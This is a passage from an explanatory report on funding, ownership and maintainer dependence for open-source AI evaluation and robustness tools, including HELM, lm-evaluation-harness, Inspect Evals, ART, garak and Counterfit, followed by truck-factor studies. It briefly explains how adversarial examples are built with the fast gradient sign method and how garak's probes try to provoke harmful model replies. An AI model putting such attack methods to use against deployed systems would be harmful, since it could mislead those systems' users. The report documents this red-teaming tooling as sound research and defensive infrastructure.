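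Connectors and data sources therefore cause more trouble than scoring formulas, but the study doesn't show how soon each part breaks. Zhao and colleagues counted issues, and an issue about a connector may be a request to support a new provider. Across all stages, missing features caused 24.3% of the issues and poor documentation 20.3%, while changes or outages in external software and services caused only 7.6%. The sample is also limited to harnesses with at least 500 stars and some activity in the previous year, so it leaves out those whose connectors nobody repairs any more.

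Scoring errors caused 8.3% of the issues, but users can easily miss them. A fault in the calculation led lm-evaluation-harness to give Llama 3.1 8B scores close to 1.0, the maximum, on a set of summarisation tests. A user discovered the fault only by comparing the scores with published ones. Connectors can also silently distort results. Llama 2 7B scored 0.615 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, through one connector and 0.070 through another. Only 8.8% of the harnesses could warn users that a score had fallen between runs.

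### HELM enters maintenance mode

CRFM built HELM to measure more than accuracy. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, a secondary account, the first evaluation covered 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 tests, called scenarios, and its measures included fairness, bias and toxicity. The developers intended HELM to be a "living" benchmark, and they kept updating it for several years. Stanford CRFM's *Blog Posts* lists a Thai exam leaderboard and a safety leaderboard from 2024, and Stanford CRFM (2025) announced an Arabic one that December. Version 0.5.16, the last release before active development ended, came out on 30 April 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* (2026). Users could not have told from that record that active development was about to end.

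Percy Liang led the project. Its lead maintainer in April 2025 was Yifan Mai, a research engineer at CRFM who had earlier worked on TensorFlow at Google, according to SCAI's *Yifan Mai* (2025). Mai also co-wrote the 2024 announcements of the Thai and safety leaderboards. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Language Model Evaluations* (2023) describes a $250,000 grant, recommended by Open Philanthropy, to pay for an additional engineer. If Stanford spent it on one engineer's salary and overheads, the money probably lasted no more than two years.

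HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* gives no reason for the decision, though it cites "the lack of bandwidth" as the reason the maintainers can no longer support research collaborations. Volunteers now maintain HELM on a best-effort basis, which suggests that paid time for the project ended or shrank. The policy doesn't specify whether a grant ran out, somebody left or CRFM changed its priorities.

The maintainers plan no new features and will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. They still accept the following contributions:

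- connectors for notable new models and providers
- notable new scenarios
- updates to connectors after a provider changes its interface
- fixes for significant bugs

Under HELM's policy, a model or scenario is notable if it is widely used, has appeared in a peer-reviewed publication or matters to a particular group of users. Contributors must open an issue and wait for a reply before sending code, so that volunteers don't have to review unwanted work. The maintainers close pull requests that have no issue attached. Contributors can add new scenarios to the code but not to the official leaderboards. Anyone who wants to maintain a public fork should talk to the maintainers first and may not claim Stanford's endorsement. The policy directs users who need active support to other open-source harnesses.

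HELM's maintainers expect the core software to keep working for an extended period, but warn that scenarios and connectors may break as providers change their interfaces or withdraw models. HELM's dependency limits support this forecast. Version 0.5.16 accepts only 3.x versions of Hugging Face's `datasets` library, so the removal of loading scripts in 4.0.0 can't break its scenarios. But researchers can't install it alongside a program that needs version 4, and such conflicts will become more common. Limiting package versions also can't protect connectors from changes on providers' servers.

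Enterprise DNA's automated listing, *HELM*, gives some idea of the first months. Its last dated reading is from 14 November 2026, and nobody at the company has checked the entry by hand. It lists 75 open issues, no release since April, a median wait of 52.3 days for a first reply, and 74 days since the last commit. If all the figures date from mid-November, the last commit was around the start of September. HELM would therefore count as active under the 180-day rule that Owotogbe and colleagues applied to robustness tools, although its leaderboards have stopped taking new evaluations.

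HELM's past results may outlast its connectors. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduced a common format and a shared dataset for evaluation results, which keep the context needed to interpret each score. Yifan Mai's Hugging Face profile lists an update of HELM's results to a newer version of that format. Researchers can reuse these scores without running HELM.

### lm-evaluation-harness and the firms that use it

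EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness repository dates from 28 August 2020. By September 2025 it had 9,961 stars, 2,670 forks and 628 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms' *lm-eval*. An automated check that August found 30 commits in 90 days but activity on only two issues. The maintainers were evidently still developing the software but could not keep up with users' reports.

Several people have led lm-evaluation-harness, though the public record doesn't show exactly when each took over. Its author list begins with Lintang Sutawika of Carnegie Mellon University, Hailey Schoelkopf, Leo Gao and Baber Abbasi. Abbasi now does much of the routine work, including eight of the 16 fixes listed for version 0.4.10 and the release of version 0.4.12. The repository had no governance file in 2025, so an outsider would struggle to find out who would take over if Abbasi stopped.

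The harness had no funding file either. Some of its funding comes indirectly, through contributors' employers. Contributors to version 0.4.12 include people at IBM, Mistral AI, Booz Allen Hamilton, MIT and Charles University in Prague. Their affiliations don't prove that they work on the harness in paid hours, but one gives her position as open source developer at IBM, so she probably does.

Firms also have a commercial reason to help, because a company that sells chips or access to models benefits when customers can run the standard tests on its product. It can add a connector to lm-evaluation-harness without waiting for EleutherAI. Version 0.4.12 added connectors for two NVIDIA programs, Intel's Gaudi processors and LiteLLM, a gateway to more than 100 providers. Other changes came from accounts whose names end in "IBM" and "amd". EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026) lists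 NVIDIA and Cohere among dozens of organisations that use the harness internally.

These contributions can become a burden, because EleutherAI's maintainers have to review each connector and take it over if the contributor disappears. In version 0.4.10 they split the connectors into separate installations, so a user of one doesn't have to install the packages for all the others. The maintainers also depend on volunteers, whose help they can't plan for. Of the 59 changes listed for version 0.4.12, 13 came from a single first-time contributor and 10 from Abbasi.

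Version 0.4.12 of lm-evaluation-harness, published on 11 May 2026, is still labelled "Alpha" on its package page, nearly six years after the project began. Developers normally use that label for early, unstable work, but here it is a poor guide to how many people rely on the harness or how well it is likely to work.

### Inspect and its shared collection

AISI develops Inspect itself, while a separate repository, Inspect Evals, holds ready-made tests for it. AISI started Inspect Evals with Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that has managed the repository under contract since January 2025. Arcadia Impact's appeal for donations on Manifund, *Inspect Evals*, lists AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and the research organisations METR and RAND among the users. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking skills, on the Inspect Evals copy.

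Inspect Evals had precarious funding even though a government institute hosted it. For September to November 2025, Arcadia asked AISI to pay for 3.0 full-time-equivalent workers instead of 1.5. AISI offered £53,000, enough for 1.2, because of budget constraints and a new requirement to include value-added tax. By then the collection had grown to more than 90 tests, or about 75 for each full-time worker.

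Arcadia had promised contributors a first response to pull requests and bug reports within three days. It estimated that keeping this promise more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of software engineering, and expected to have fewer than 45. The $50,000 it was seeking would bring its three-month budget to £90,000, enough for about three full-time workers. At that rate, a year would cost £360,000.

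Donors on Manifund provided the money. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, gave $10,000, and Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over in the long term.

The appeal names six staff members who would work a total of 109 to 133 hours a week. The technical lead, Jay Bailey, a former AISI research engineer, would work 40 of those hours, so no one would do much more than a third of the work. Few of the tools described so far would still have five paid people who know the code if their busiest maintainer left.

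Harnesses with paid maintainers still broke in the usual ways. Arcadia reported that the move to version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's `datasets` had stopped some tests from running, and that conflicts between dependencies could change a test's behavior without anyone noticing. AISI and CAISI staff complained that they had to check the tests themselves before trusting them.

### Adding tests and retiring them

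Maintainers of a shared collection have to decide which tests are worth their time. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) say that, for Inspect Evals, they preferred tests that had research citations, came from credible groups, still challenged leading models, and had published results for comparison. They also favoured tests in which a model carries out a task rather than answers simple questions.

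Volunteers do much of the initial work. In each five-week programme, a technical project manager supervises five to ten engineers, who plan a test, adapt it from the original paper and check one another's versions. AISI paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy supported the volunteer programmes.

Before accepting a test, the maintainers run a leading model on part of it and investigate if the score differs from the published one by more than 5%. To limit costs, contributors often use a random sample of 10–20% of the questions or spend at most $100. Such small samples make the check unreliable. Suppose the published score is 70%, the new version is correct, and the limit means five percentage points. With 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), about 4.6 points, so the correct version would fail nearly one time in four. A faulty version that lowered the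 true score by five points would pass about half the time. With 1,000 questions, the correct version would fail fewer than one time in 1,000. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that sampling adds noise and can miss rare but important cases.

The maintainers also repeat some of these checks by hand whenever a test changes, so each new test adds ongoing work. Abbas and colleagues give no rule for removing tests, but their criteria for adding them suggest one, since a test that no longer distinguishes between the leading models would not qualify today.

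Some such tests are still worth keeping. Arcadia reports that users run existing tests to check that they have set up a new model correctly, and an easy test with a well-known score suits that purpose. Maintainers could freeze a test instead of deleting it, keeping its code and last verified result without promising to repair it. HELM's maintainers have in effect done this with their whole collection, though they still accept outside repairs.

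### Name, staff or users

| Harness | Host | Known funding | Maintainers | Latest release or size on record | Declared status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Stanford CRFM | Open Philanthropy grant, 2023 | Volunteers; Yifan Mai led in 2025 | 0.5.16, 30 April 2026 | Maintenance mode |
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI | None declared; some contributors' employers | Baber Abbasi and many contributors | 0.4.12, 11 May 2026 | Alpha |
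| Inspect Evals | AISI, with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute | AISI, Open Philanthropy, Manifund donors | Six staff named in autumn 2025 | More than 90 tests, September 2025 | Open to contributions |

An institution's name explains the least about whether its software stays maintained. Stanford is the most famous of the three hosts, but its harness, HELM, is the one that stopped adding features. The repository for Microsoft's robustness tool PromptBench is archived. An institution can host the code and add some credibility with funders, but somebody still has to repair the connectors.

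Paid staff are probably the best explanation for how quickly that work happens. Arcadia expected a cut in paid hours to slow its reviews and probably leave more bugs unresolved, though donors then covered the gap. HELM's measured 52-day wait for a first reply also fits this explanation when compared with Arcadia's three-day target, though a target doesn't show how long replies actually take. But paid staff can keep a harness in good condition only while they are funded, and their budget can shrink within months.

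The best explanation for long-term survival is having outside users who repair the software as well as use it. lm-evaluation-harness is the oldest of the three and has no declared funder, but companies need it to work with their own products. HELM's outside partners worked with CRFM on new leaderboards, but those projects took up the maintainers' time, and in June 2026 the maintainers stopped supporting such collaborations, among other things. Three harnesses are too few to settle the matter, and even lm-evaluation-harness, which gets the most support from its users, still relies on Abbasi to review and release their contributions.

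## Company ownership of safety tools

Companies that use lm-evaluation-harness contribute code to it and leave EleutherAI in charge. Other companies have taken on a whole tool. This kind of adoption seems to solve the problem of abandonment, since a company can pay people to maintain the tool. It takes four forms, each giving the company control of something different.

| Arrangement | Example | What the company controls |
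|---|---|---|
| It hires the author | Leon Derczynski, who wrote garak, at NVIDIA by August 2024 | The author's working hours |
| It takes over the repository | garak, in NVIDIA's GitHub account by December 2024 | Who may change the code and publish releases |
| It builds the tool itself | Microsoft's Counterfit and PromptBench | The code, the name and the staff |
| It gives the tool to a foundation | IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), from June 2020 | The hours of its own staff |

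A company's role in a safety tool can change. IBM built ART and later donated it, and NVIDIA employed garak's author before taking over his code.

### Attacking a model with altered inputs

ART and CleverHans are both libraries for making adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a model to give a wrong answer. One of the simplest methods, the fast gradient sign method, changes every number in the input by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error:

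x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*(x, y))

Here *L* measures how wrong the model is about input x, whose correct label is y. Tiny changes add up because inputs contain many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that average 0.01 in size. Changing each number by 1/255 of its range, which nobody would notice, can shift the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9.

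The library needs separate code for each framework because it has to obtain the gradient from whichever one runs the model. Researchers also keep inventing new attacks. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that an outdated robustness test can create a false sense of security, because a model may withstand every attack in an old library and fail against a newer attack.

### CleverHans and ART

In January 2026 CleverHans had 6,402 stars and 108 contributors, and ART had 5,784 stars and 109 contributors. ART was active, but CleverHans had received no commit since 2023. Interest had shifted to ART much earlier. CleverHans gained 972 stars in 2019 and ART gained 614, but ART was gaining more per year by 2020, and in 2025 it gained 837 to CleverHans's 221.

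Owotogbe and colleagues classify CleverHans as academic, although companies were involved early on. The documentation of CleverHans 1.0.0 lists three maintainers: Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, and Nicolas Papernot and Ryan Sheatsley of Pennsylvania State University. The project's mailing list gives the repository's address under OpenAI's account. An older README, copied by Ecosyste.ms, places it under TensorFlow's, which also hosted Lucid. By the time of the *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Goodfellow had a Google e-mail address. The repository seems to have moved when he changed employers, and neither company kept it permanently. According to a README copy on GitHub, a laboratory at the University of Toronto now maintains the library.

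Unlike Lucid's maintainers, CleverHans's maintainers moved their library to newer frameworks. Since version 4.0.0 it has supported PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 and JAX, another Google framework. They also narrowed its scope to reference versions of attacks, which should have made it easier to maintain. But 4.0.0 was still the latest release in September 2025, and Ecosyste.ms dates the last push to 10 April 2024. The README still describes the library as "under continual development".

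ART has 74 attacks and 37 defences, while CleverHans has 18 attacks and one defence. A library of ART's size needs a team, which IBM supplied. The company released ART in 2018 and kept its own researchers working on it after handing it to the Linux Foundation. VentureBeat's *When is ART useful* describes several years of the work as part of a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

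### What the foundation supplied

The technical committee of the Linux Foundation's AI body voted on 18 June 2020 to host ART, according to Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, three IBM executives. It accepted two other IBM toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and AI Explainability 360, on the same day. That September, LF AI (2020) promised the projects "neutral open governance", so that their direction would not rest with one company.

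The foundation offers to hold a project's trademark and other assets. When ART graduated, LF AI & Data (the foundation's later name) said the toolbox also received help with programme management, events, legal matters and marketing, none of which involves repairing code. After the donation, IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* still described development as led by an IBM team, and the project leader at graduation, Beat Buesser, worked for IBM. The foundation therefore protected ART against IBM taking back the name, but the toolbox's upkeep still depended heavily on IBM.

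The two other toolkits had the same donor, host and starting date as ART. LF AI & Data's *proposing projects* page records ART's graduation on 15 February 2022. The other two were still in incubation in October 2024, when staff stopped updating that page, almost three years after the toolkits' 18-month milestone. To graduate, a project needs code from at least five organisations, according to Bitol, another of the foundation's projects, which has met the requirement. ART had contributors and adopters at Intel, Microsoft, MITRE and several universities. Buesser credited the foundation with significantly enlarging that community, but the other two toolkits did not get as far with the same offer.

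Graduation is also weak evidence that a project is still maintained. beam's *Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained?* (2026) dates ART's last commit to 13 November 2025, 69 days before Owotogbe and colleagues made their count. If that is right and no commit followed, ART became inactive under their 180-day rule in mid-May 2026. OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* dates the last push to 12 December, though that push may have gone to a side branch. The same page lists a push to AI Fairness 360, which was still officially in incubation in 2024, on the day before the check in June.

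Both trackers come from outside the project, and beam flags decline aggressively by its own description. The Linux Foundation, which hosts ART, gives a more favourable rating. In October 2026 its page *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* labelled ART "Active", though the health score was 43 out of 65, which the page attributed to slow development. Three maintainers could merge changes, and the median response took 30 days. Development has evidently slowed, but ART has not been abandoned.

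Some of its earlier activity was automated too. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Trusted-AI / adversarial-robustness-toolbox issue stats*, from July 2025, attributes 207 of 372 recorded pull requests to bots, which typically propose dependency updates. Under the 180-day rule, merging one of these updates can keep a project classified as active for another six months.

Many people still rely on ART. In 30 days in June 2026, pepy.tech counted 27,716 downloads of *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, including automated ones, and it listed 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest version. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a security flaw in every version up to that one. A malicious model file can run an attacker's code when it is loaded by ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning jobs. Researchers who only import ART's attacks probably never use that component, but by June nobody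 had published a newer release for the people who do.

### garak at NVIDIA

garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit) is a scanner for weaknesses in language models. A probe sends the model prompts of one kind, such as instructions disguised in an unusual encoding. A detector then checks each reply for the failure that the probe tries to provoke, and garak reports the failure rate. It requests ten replies per prompt by default, because models answer differently each time. If a model gives a harmful reply 5% of the time, one attempt will reveal the problem with probability 5%, while ten will reveal it with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

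Ecosyste.ms dates the garak repository to 10 May 2023. Derczynski is a professor at ITU Copenhagen and, according to NVIDIA's *Leon Derczynski*, the company's principal research scientist for language model security. NVIDIA had hired him by August 2024, when he and Erick Galinkin demonstrated garak at the hacker conference DEF CON and the company described both as its researchers. DEF CON's programme entry, *Garak*, still listed the code under Derczynski's own account. By December, NVIDIA was asking people with older copies to switch to the company's address, in *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*.

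The tool therefore changed owners but kept its lead maintainer. Derczynski runs it with the team behind NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for restricting what language model applications do. He also has colleagues who know the code, since the 2024 paper on garak has five authors, including Galinkin. He is in a far better position than Bryce Meyer, who had to raise money a few months at a time to maintain TransformerLens.

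Garak's scope doesn't seem to have narrowed. The December 2024 README lists connectors for NIM, NVIDIA's service for running models, and for OpenAI, Cohere, Groq and others, so researchers can still use garak on other companies' models. The licence remained Apache 2.0, and the copyright notice still carried Derczynski's name. In *garak* (January 2026), NVIDIA invited support requests at a company e-mail address and mentioned that many companies had built products on the tool.

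garak had 4,420 stars in May 2025 and about 10,000 a year later, when Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak* counted 99 contributors. NVIDIA's backing probably helped, but interest in attacks on language models was growing anyway, and nobody can say how garak would have fared in Derczynski's own account. It also had 351 open issues in May 2025, so paid staff had not cleared the queue.

### Two Microsoft tools that lapsed

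Counterfit began as a set of scripts that Microsoft used to attack its own AI systems, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft open sources Counterfit, an AI security risk assessment tool*. Microsoft turned them into a command-line program and released it in 2021. The program runs attacks from other libraries, including ART, so it could offer 82 attacks after only 64 commits. Reusing these attacks saved a lot of coding, but changes to any of the libraries could break Counterfit.

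Microsoft's Counterfit had received no push since 4 October 2023 when Ecosyste.ms checked it in March 2025. Owotogbe and colleagues record a commit later in 2025, but none in the 180 days before their count. An April 2026 copy of the README contains setup instructions for Python 3.8, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2024, and a note that Windows and macOS users should stay tuned for an update. Microsoft had not archived the repository by January 2026, so a newcomer could easily think the project is still maintained.

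PromptBench, Microsoft's library for testing language models on altered prompts, was developed for a shorter time than Counterfit. Its first commit was in 2023 and its last in 2024, and Microsoft then archived it. It gained 1,386 stars in its first year and another 319 in 2025, after development had stopped. Once it was archived, GitHub would have shown visitors a banner saying so, a warning that Counterfit's users did not get.

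The commit dates don't show whether a reorganisation, a departure or a new product ended either project. A lack of money is unlikely to be the reason, since one engineer's salary is trivial to Microsoft. More likely, no team there still needed the tools for its own work, which is roughly what happened to Lucid.

### Counting the 28 tools by owner

In their text, Owotogbe and colleagues write that company-backed tools more often show recent development. Their table of tools gives these figures for January 2026:

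| Origin | Tools | Active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 7 | 2 (ART, LLMart) | 29% |
| Academic | 20 | 3 (SecML Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL) | 15% |
| Individual | 1 | 0 | 0% |

In the text, industry accounts for 17.85% of the tools (five) and universities for 78.57% (22), but the table marks seven industry tools and 20 university tools. The paper does not explain which two tools are classified differently.

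Either way, the numbers are too small to support a conclusion. If the five active tools were a random pick from the 28, they would include two or more of the seven industry tools about 37% of the time. With five industry tools, the chance is about 21%. If ART alone had gone quiet a few months earlier, 14% of industry tools and 15% of university tools would have counted as active.

Age also distorts the comparison. LLMart began in 2024 and ASTRA-RL in 2025, so neither had had much time to become inactive. Among tools that began by 2023, one of six from industry and two of 16 from universities were still active. The labels are also crude, as the history of CleverHans shows, and they do not distinguish a tool with a paid team from one that an employee published and then left unmaintained.

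### What adoption costs

A company's priorities follow its products and customers. With a US Defense Department programme, IBM built an extension of ART called HEART, which DATAWorks' *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes as emphasising the department's needs, including drones and surveillance. IBM Research now lists its Dublin security team's topics as guardrails and red-teaming for generative AI, and privacy. Most of ART's attacks date from an earlier period, when researchers mainly worried about classifiers. IBM has not announced any withdrawal from ART, but commits have slowed, as one would expect if its researchers had turned to newer problems. Outside users have no say in such a shift, even in a foundation project, if one firm supplies most of the skilled labour.

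In version 1.20.0, ART's maintainers removed support for two old frameworks, TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with every attack that worked only in those frameworks (NewReleases, *ART 1.20.0*). Anyone repeating an old evaluation with one of these attacks now has to use an earlier version of ART. Volunteer maintainers make such cuts too, so company ownership isn't the cause, and supporting the old frameworks would have taken time from other work.

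The tools' licences limit the risk of company ownership. ART and Counterfit use the permissive MIT licence and garak uses Apache 2.0, so a company that later closed its version could not withdraw the copies already published. Microsoft asks most of Counterfit's contributors to sign an agreement granting it rights to their work, which would make it easier to publish later versions on other terms, though there is no sign that it has tried. Foundation ownership helps mainly by letting new maintainers keep a tool's name, whereas a group that forks a company's tool usually has to rename it and win back the users.

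Reorganisation is the hardest risk to predict. Outsiders can often guess when a PhD or a grant will end, but a company can reassign a team in a week without telling the people who use its free software. If it also archives the repository, a volunteer who wants to maintain the software has to fork it.

### Compared with no maintainer

The usual reply to these complaints is that most research tools never had company backing in the first place. Seventeen of the 20 academic tools in the table were inactive. ART was still receiving commits eight years after its first, while the median robustness tool went inactive after about three and a half. Counterfit would probably never have been released publicly without Microsoft, and users lost nothing by having it for a few years.

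This reply is strong for garak. Derczynski could have maintained it alone for a time, as Johnny Lin did with Neuronpedia, but he would have had to handle hundreds of open issues alongside a professor's other duties. The reply is weaker for PromptBench, because a well-known company's free library can discourage other people from writing or funding their own, and researchers who built on PromptBench had about a year of development before it stopped. It is impossible to tell from repository records how much PromptBench discouraged alternatives.

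Hiring the author can work better than the other three arrangements, because the person who understands the code is paid to keep working on it. However, the author can leave. Goodfellow's employers hosted CleverHans for a while, but the library ended up back in a university laboratory. NVIDIA has other paid researchers who know garak, so the tool has a better chance of surviving Derczynski's departure, provided the company still wants a scanner that works on everyone's models.

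## Measuring dependence on one person: the truck factor

The truck factor, also called the bus factor, is the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave a project in serious trouble. It measures how well a project is protected against losing people like Leon Derczynski, garak's lead maintainer. A project that only one person understands has a truck factor of 1.

People worried about software depending on one person before the term "truck factor" existed. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) describes how, in 1994, someone posted a fake announcement of the death of Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, on the language's mailing list. The poster, who worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had just left a meeting where the main objection to using Python was its dependence on van Rossum.

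Developers of a small project can usually name the people it depends on, but researchers studying thousands of projects have to estimate the truck factor from commit histories.

### From commit history to a number

Avelino and colleagues wrote a program that first lists a project's source files, leaving out documentation, images and code copied from other projects. It merges accounts that seem to belong to the same person and follows each file through changes of name. It then gives every developer who has worked on a file a score, the degree of authorship:

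DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 FA + 0.164 DL − 0.321 ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, AC is the number everybody else has made, and ln is the natural logarithm. The coefficients come from earlier experiments on other software. Creating a file adds as much to the score as nearly seven later changes (1.098 / 0.164). Other people's changes lower the score, but each lowers it less than the one before.

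The program divides each developer's score for a file by the highest score for that file. It counts the developer as an author of the file if the result is above 0.75 and the original score is at least 3.293. "Author" here means someone who could probably maintain the file, and a file can have several.

The program removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, and so on, until more than half of the files have no author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

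The table describes an invented interpretability library with six files and three developers, Ana, Ben and Chloe. It counts only changes made after a file was created, and a dash means that the developer never touched the file.

| File | Creator | Later changes (Ana / Ben / Chloe) | Ana's score | Ben's score | Chloe's score | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `model.py` | Ana | 10 / 4 / 0 | 5.51 | 3.18 | – | Ana |
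| `hooks.py` | Ana | 2 / 2 / 0 | 4.37 | 3.27 | – | Ana |
| `loading.py` | Ana | 5 / 0 / 1 | 4.99 | – | 2.88 | Ana |
| `cache.py` | Ana | 3 / 1 / 0 | 4.66 | 3.01 | – | Ana |
| `plots.py` | Ben | 0 / 4 / 0 | – | 5.05 | – | Ben |
| `metrics.py` | Chloe | 1 / 0 / 2 | 3.10 | – | 4.50 | Chloe |

Ana's score for `model.py`, for example, is 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 10 − 0.321 × ln 5, or 5.51. She is the only author of four of the six files. Without her, more than half the files have no author, so the program stops and the truck factor is 1.

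Ben narrowly fails to qualify as an author of `hooks.py`. If he changes the file once more, his score rises to 3.43 and Ana's falls to 4.27. His score is then 80% of hers, and both count as authors. Removing Ana now leaves three files, exactly half, without an author. The program stops only when more than half have none, so it removes Ben too. One commit has therefore doubled the truck factor to 2, although the project depends on Ana almost as much as before.

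The formula also doesn't account for time. If Ana left for good, the program would still count her as an author of `model.py` until Ben had made a total of 26 changes to it, even if that took him ten years.

### Checking the estimates against developers

Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular GitHub projects. The truck factor was 1 for 34% of them and 2 for another 31%. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57. An earlier version of the study, *What is the Truck Factor of popular GitHub applications?*, also covered 133 projects but reported a truck factor of 1 for 46% of them. The choice of which files to include can change the result even more. Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers included its thousands of installation recipes and 2 when they left them out.

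The researchers then asked the projects' developers about the results and got usable answers for 62 projects. For 49 of these, the developers agreed at least partly that the program had found the main developers. Those who disagreed mostly said that other people had since taken over. For 30 projects, the developers agreed at least partly that losing the people named would put the project in trouble. For 27, they disagreed, usually because they thought someone else could step in. Two projects had already lost the one developer named and found a replacement. A third, the GitHub app PocketHub, had nearly stopped after GitHub gave it up.

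Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira (2017), in *A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors*, tested the method on 35 projects against truck factors given by the projects' developers. It was correct for all 20 projects with a truck factor of 1, but for only four of the 13 with a truck factor between 2 and 5. The test was partly circular, because the developers of 20 of the 35 projects had accepted the method's own estimate, and those of another seven had corrected the estimate after seeing it. The developers of the other eight had seen no estimate. By subtraction, the method was right for four or five of those eight (the paper's totals differ by one).

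For *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022), Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues surveyed 269 software engineers and interviewed 12 engineers at length. Survey respondents rated the loss of everyone who understood a crucial part of the code as the most serious of seven common problems in team development. In the previous year, 63% had worked on at least one project where they felt a high risk of this. Only 19% had ever been told the bus factor of a project they worked on.

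The engineers' views suggest that the method is too optimistic in two ways. Most of them thought a project would be in trouble if it lost the people who wrote fewer than 20% of its files, whereas the method sets the limit at half. By the engineers' standard, the invented library has a truck factor of 1 with or without Ben's extra change. Ferreira and colleagues found that a limit of one half matched developers' answers best, but in many of those answers developers were accepting estimates made with that limit. The engineers also thought that knowledge of a file fades quickly. They disagreed about the speed, but their median answer was that half of it is gone in four months. At that rate, someone who stopped working on a file a year ago has an eighth of that knowledge left.

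Some interviewees had taken over code after everyone who understood it had left. One described needing up to six months of full-time work to get a project back on track, and two had seen parts of a system rewritten from scratch.

Jabrayilzade and colleagues built a version of the method that gives less weight to older contributions and counts code reviews and meetings. On 13 projects at the software company JetBrains, its average error was 5.46 developers, compared with 5.80 for the 2016 method. The improvement was small, partly because the researchers had little data on code reviews. In two of the 13 projects, the 2016 method classified someone as a key developer who had not committed anything for more than a year and a half.

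### When all the core developers leave

A low truck factor matters only if people leave. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, calculated the truck factor of 1,932 popular GitHub projects for each year of their history. At some point, 315 (16%) had lost all the developers who made up their truck factor. Most of these losses happened in projects with a truck factor of 1, and 59% happened within the first two years of development.

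Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning that at least one other person did enough work to enter the truck factor. In 86% of the recoveries, a single person was responsible, either a newcomer or an existing contributor. About two thirds of the recoveries came within a year, and very few after three years.

The researchers' definition of departure affects both percentages. They counted a developer as gone if that person's last commit came at least a year before the most recent commit by anyone. If a project's only developer quits and nobody else commits afterward, the last commit is that developer's own, so the loss isn't counted. The study therefore probably underestimates how often projects lose their core developers. The 41% recovery rate covers only projects that somebody was still working on a year or more later, which were better placed than most.

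Thirty-three of the new core developers answered a survey about why they had stepped in. Seventeen used the software themselves, often at work, and needed a bug fixed or a feature added. Eleven wanted to contribute to open source, and only five said they wanted to keep the project from ending. Twelve said that friendly, active owners had made stepping in easier. The most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by difficulty in getting permission to change the main repository, which five people mentioned. Some of them could not get permission because the old maintainers were no longer around.

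In just over half of the recovered projects, all the new core developers had contributed before the loss. A safety tool with many downstream users therefore has possible successors only if some of those users already contribute code and someone remains to give them access.

### Is the danger a myth?

*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects. Its full title calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue for open-source communities, but its results suggest nearly the opposite.

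| | Avelino and colleagues, 2019 | Nourry and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| How the researchers chose them | Most-starred projects in six languages | At least 20 stars, 10 contributors and two years of history |
| Lost all truck-factor developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Share of these that recovered | 41% | 27% |
| Lost them and did not recover, as a share of all projects | 10% | 65% |
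| Age of recovered projects when the loss occurred | Younger than the others | Older than the others |

Nourry and colleagues found that nearly all projects lose their core developers and that most of these projects never find new ones. They describe core developers as vital to a project's survival, and the first year as the time of greatest risk. Their title might mean that such losses are too common to count as a crisis, but they don't argue this, or that the losses are harmless.

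Differences in method explain most of the gap between 16% and 90%. Nourry and colleagues seem to have counted a developer as gone after a year without commits, whether or not anyone else was still working on the project, so their count included projects that had stopped. It may also have included some developers who were taking a long break. Their sample also contained many small projects with few users, and users are the most likely to take over a project.

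The two studies conflict on which projects recover. In the 2019 study, recovered projects had a median age of three years at the time of the loss, compared with four for the others. The researchers suggested that some older projects might be finished. Nourry and colleagues found that recovered projects were older, and suggested that these had had time to build up a community. Both explanations could be right, because a four-year-old project among the most popular on GitHub may be complete, while a typical one-year-old project may not have any users yet. Nourry and colleagues report only that the age difference is statistically significant, and even a trivial difference would be significant in so large a sample.

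The evidence shows that losing the core developers is common and usually permanent, but not how much this harms users, which neither study measured. The 2024 figures are probably the better guide for academic safety tools, because few such tools are among the most popular projects on GitHub. However, 15 of the 28 robustness tools that Owotogbe and colleagues studied had fewer than ten contributors, so the 2024 study would have excluded them as too small.

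### Estimates for safety libraries

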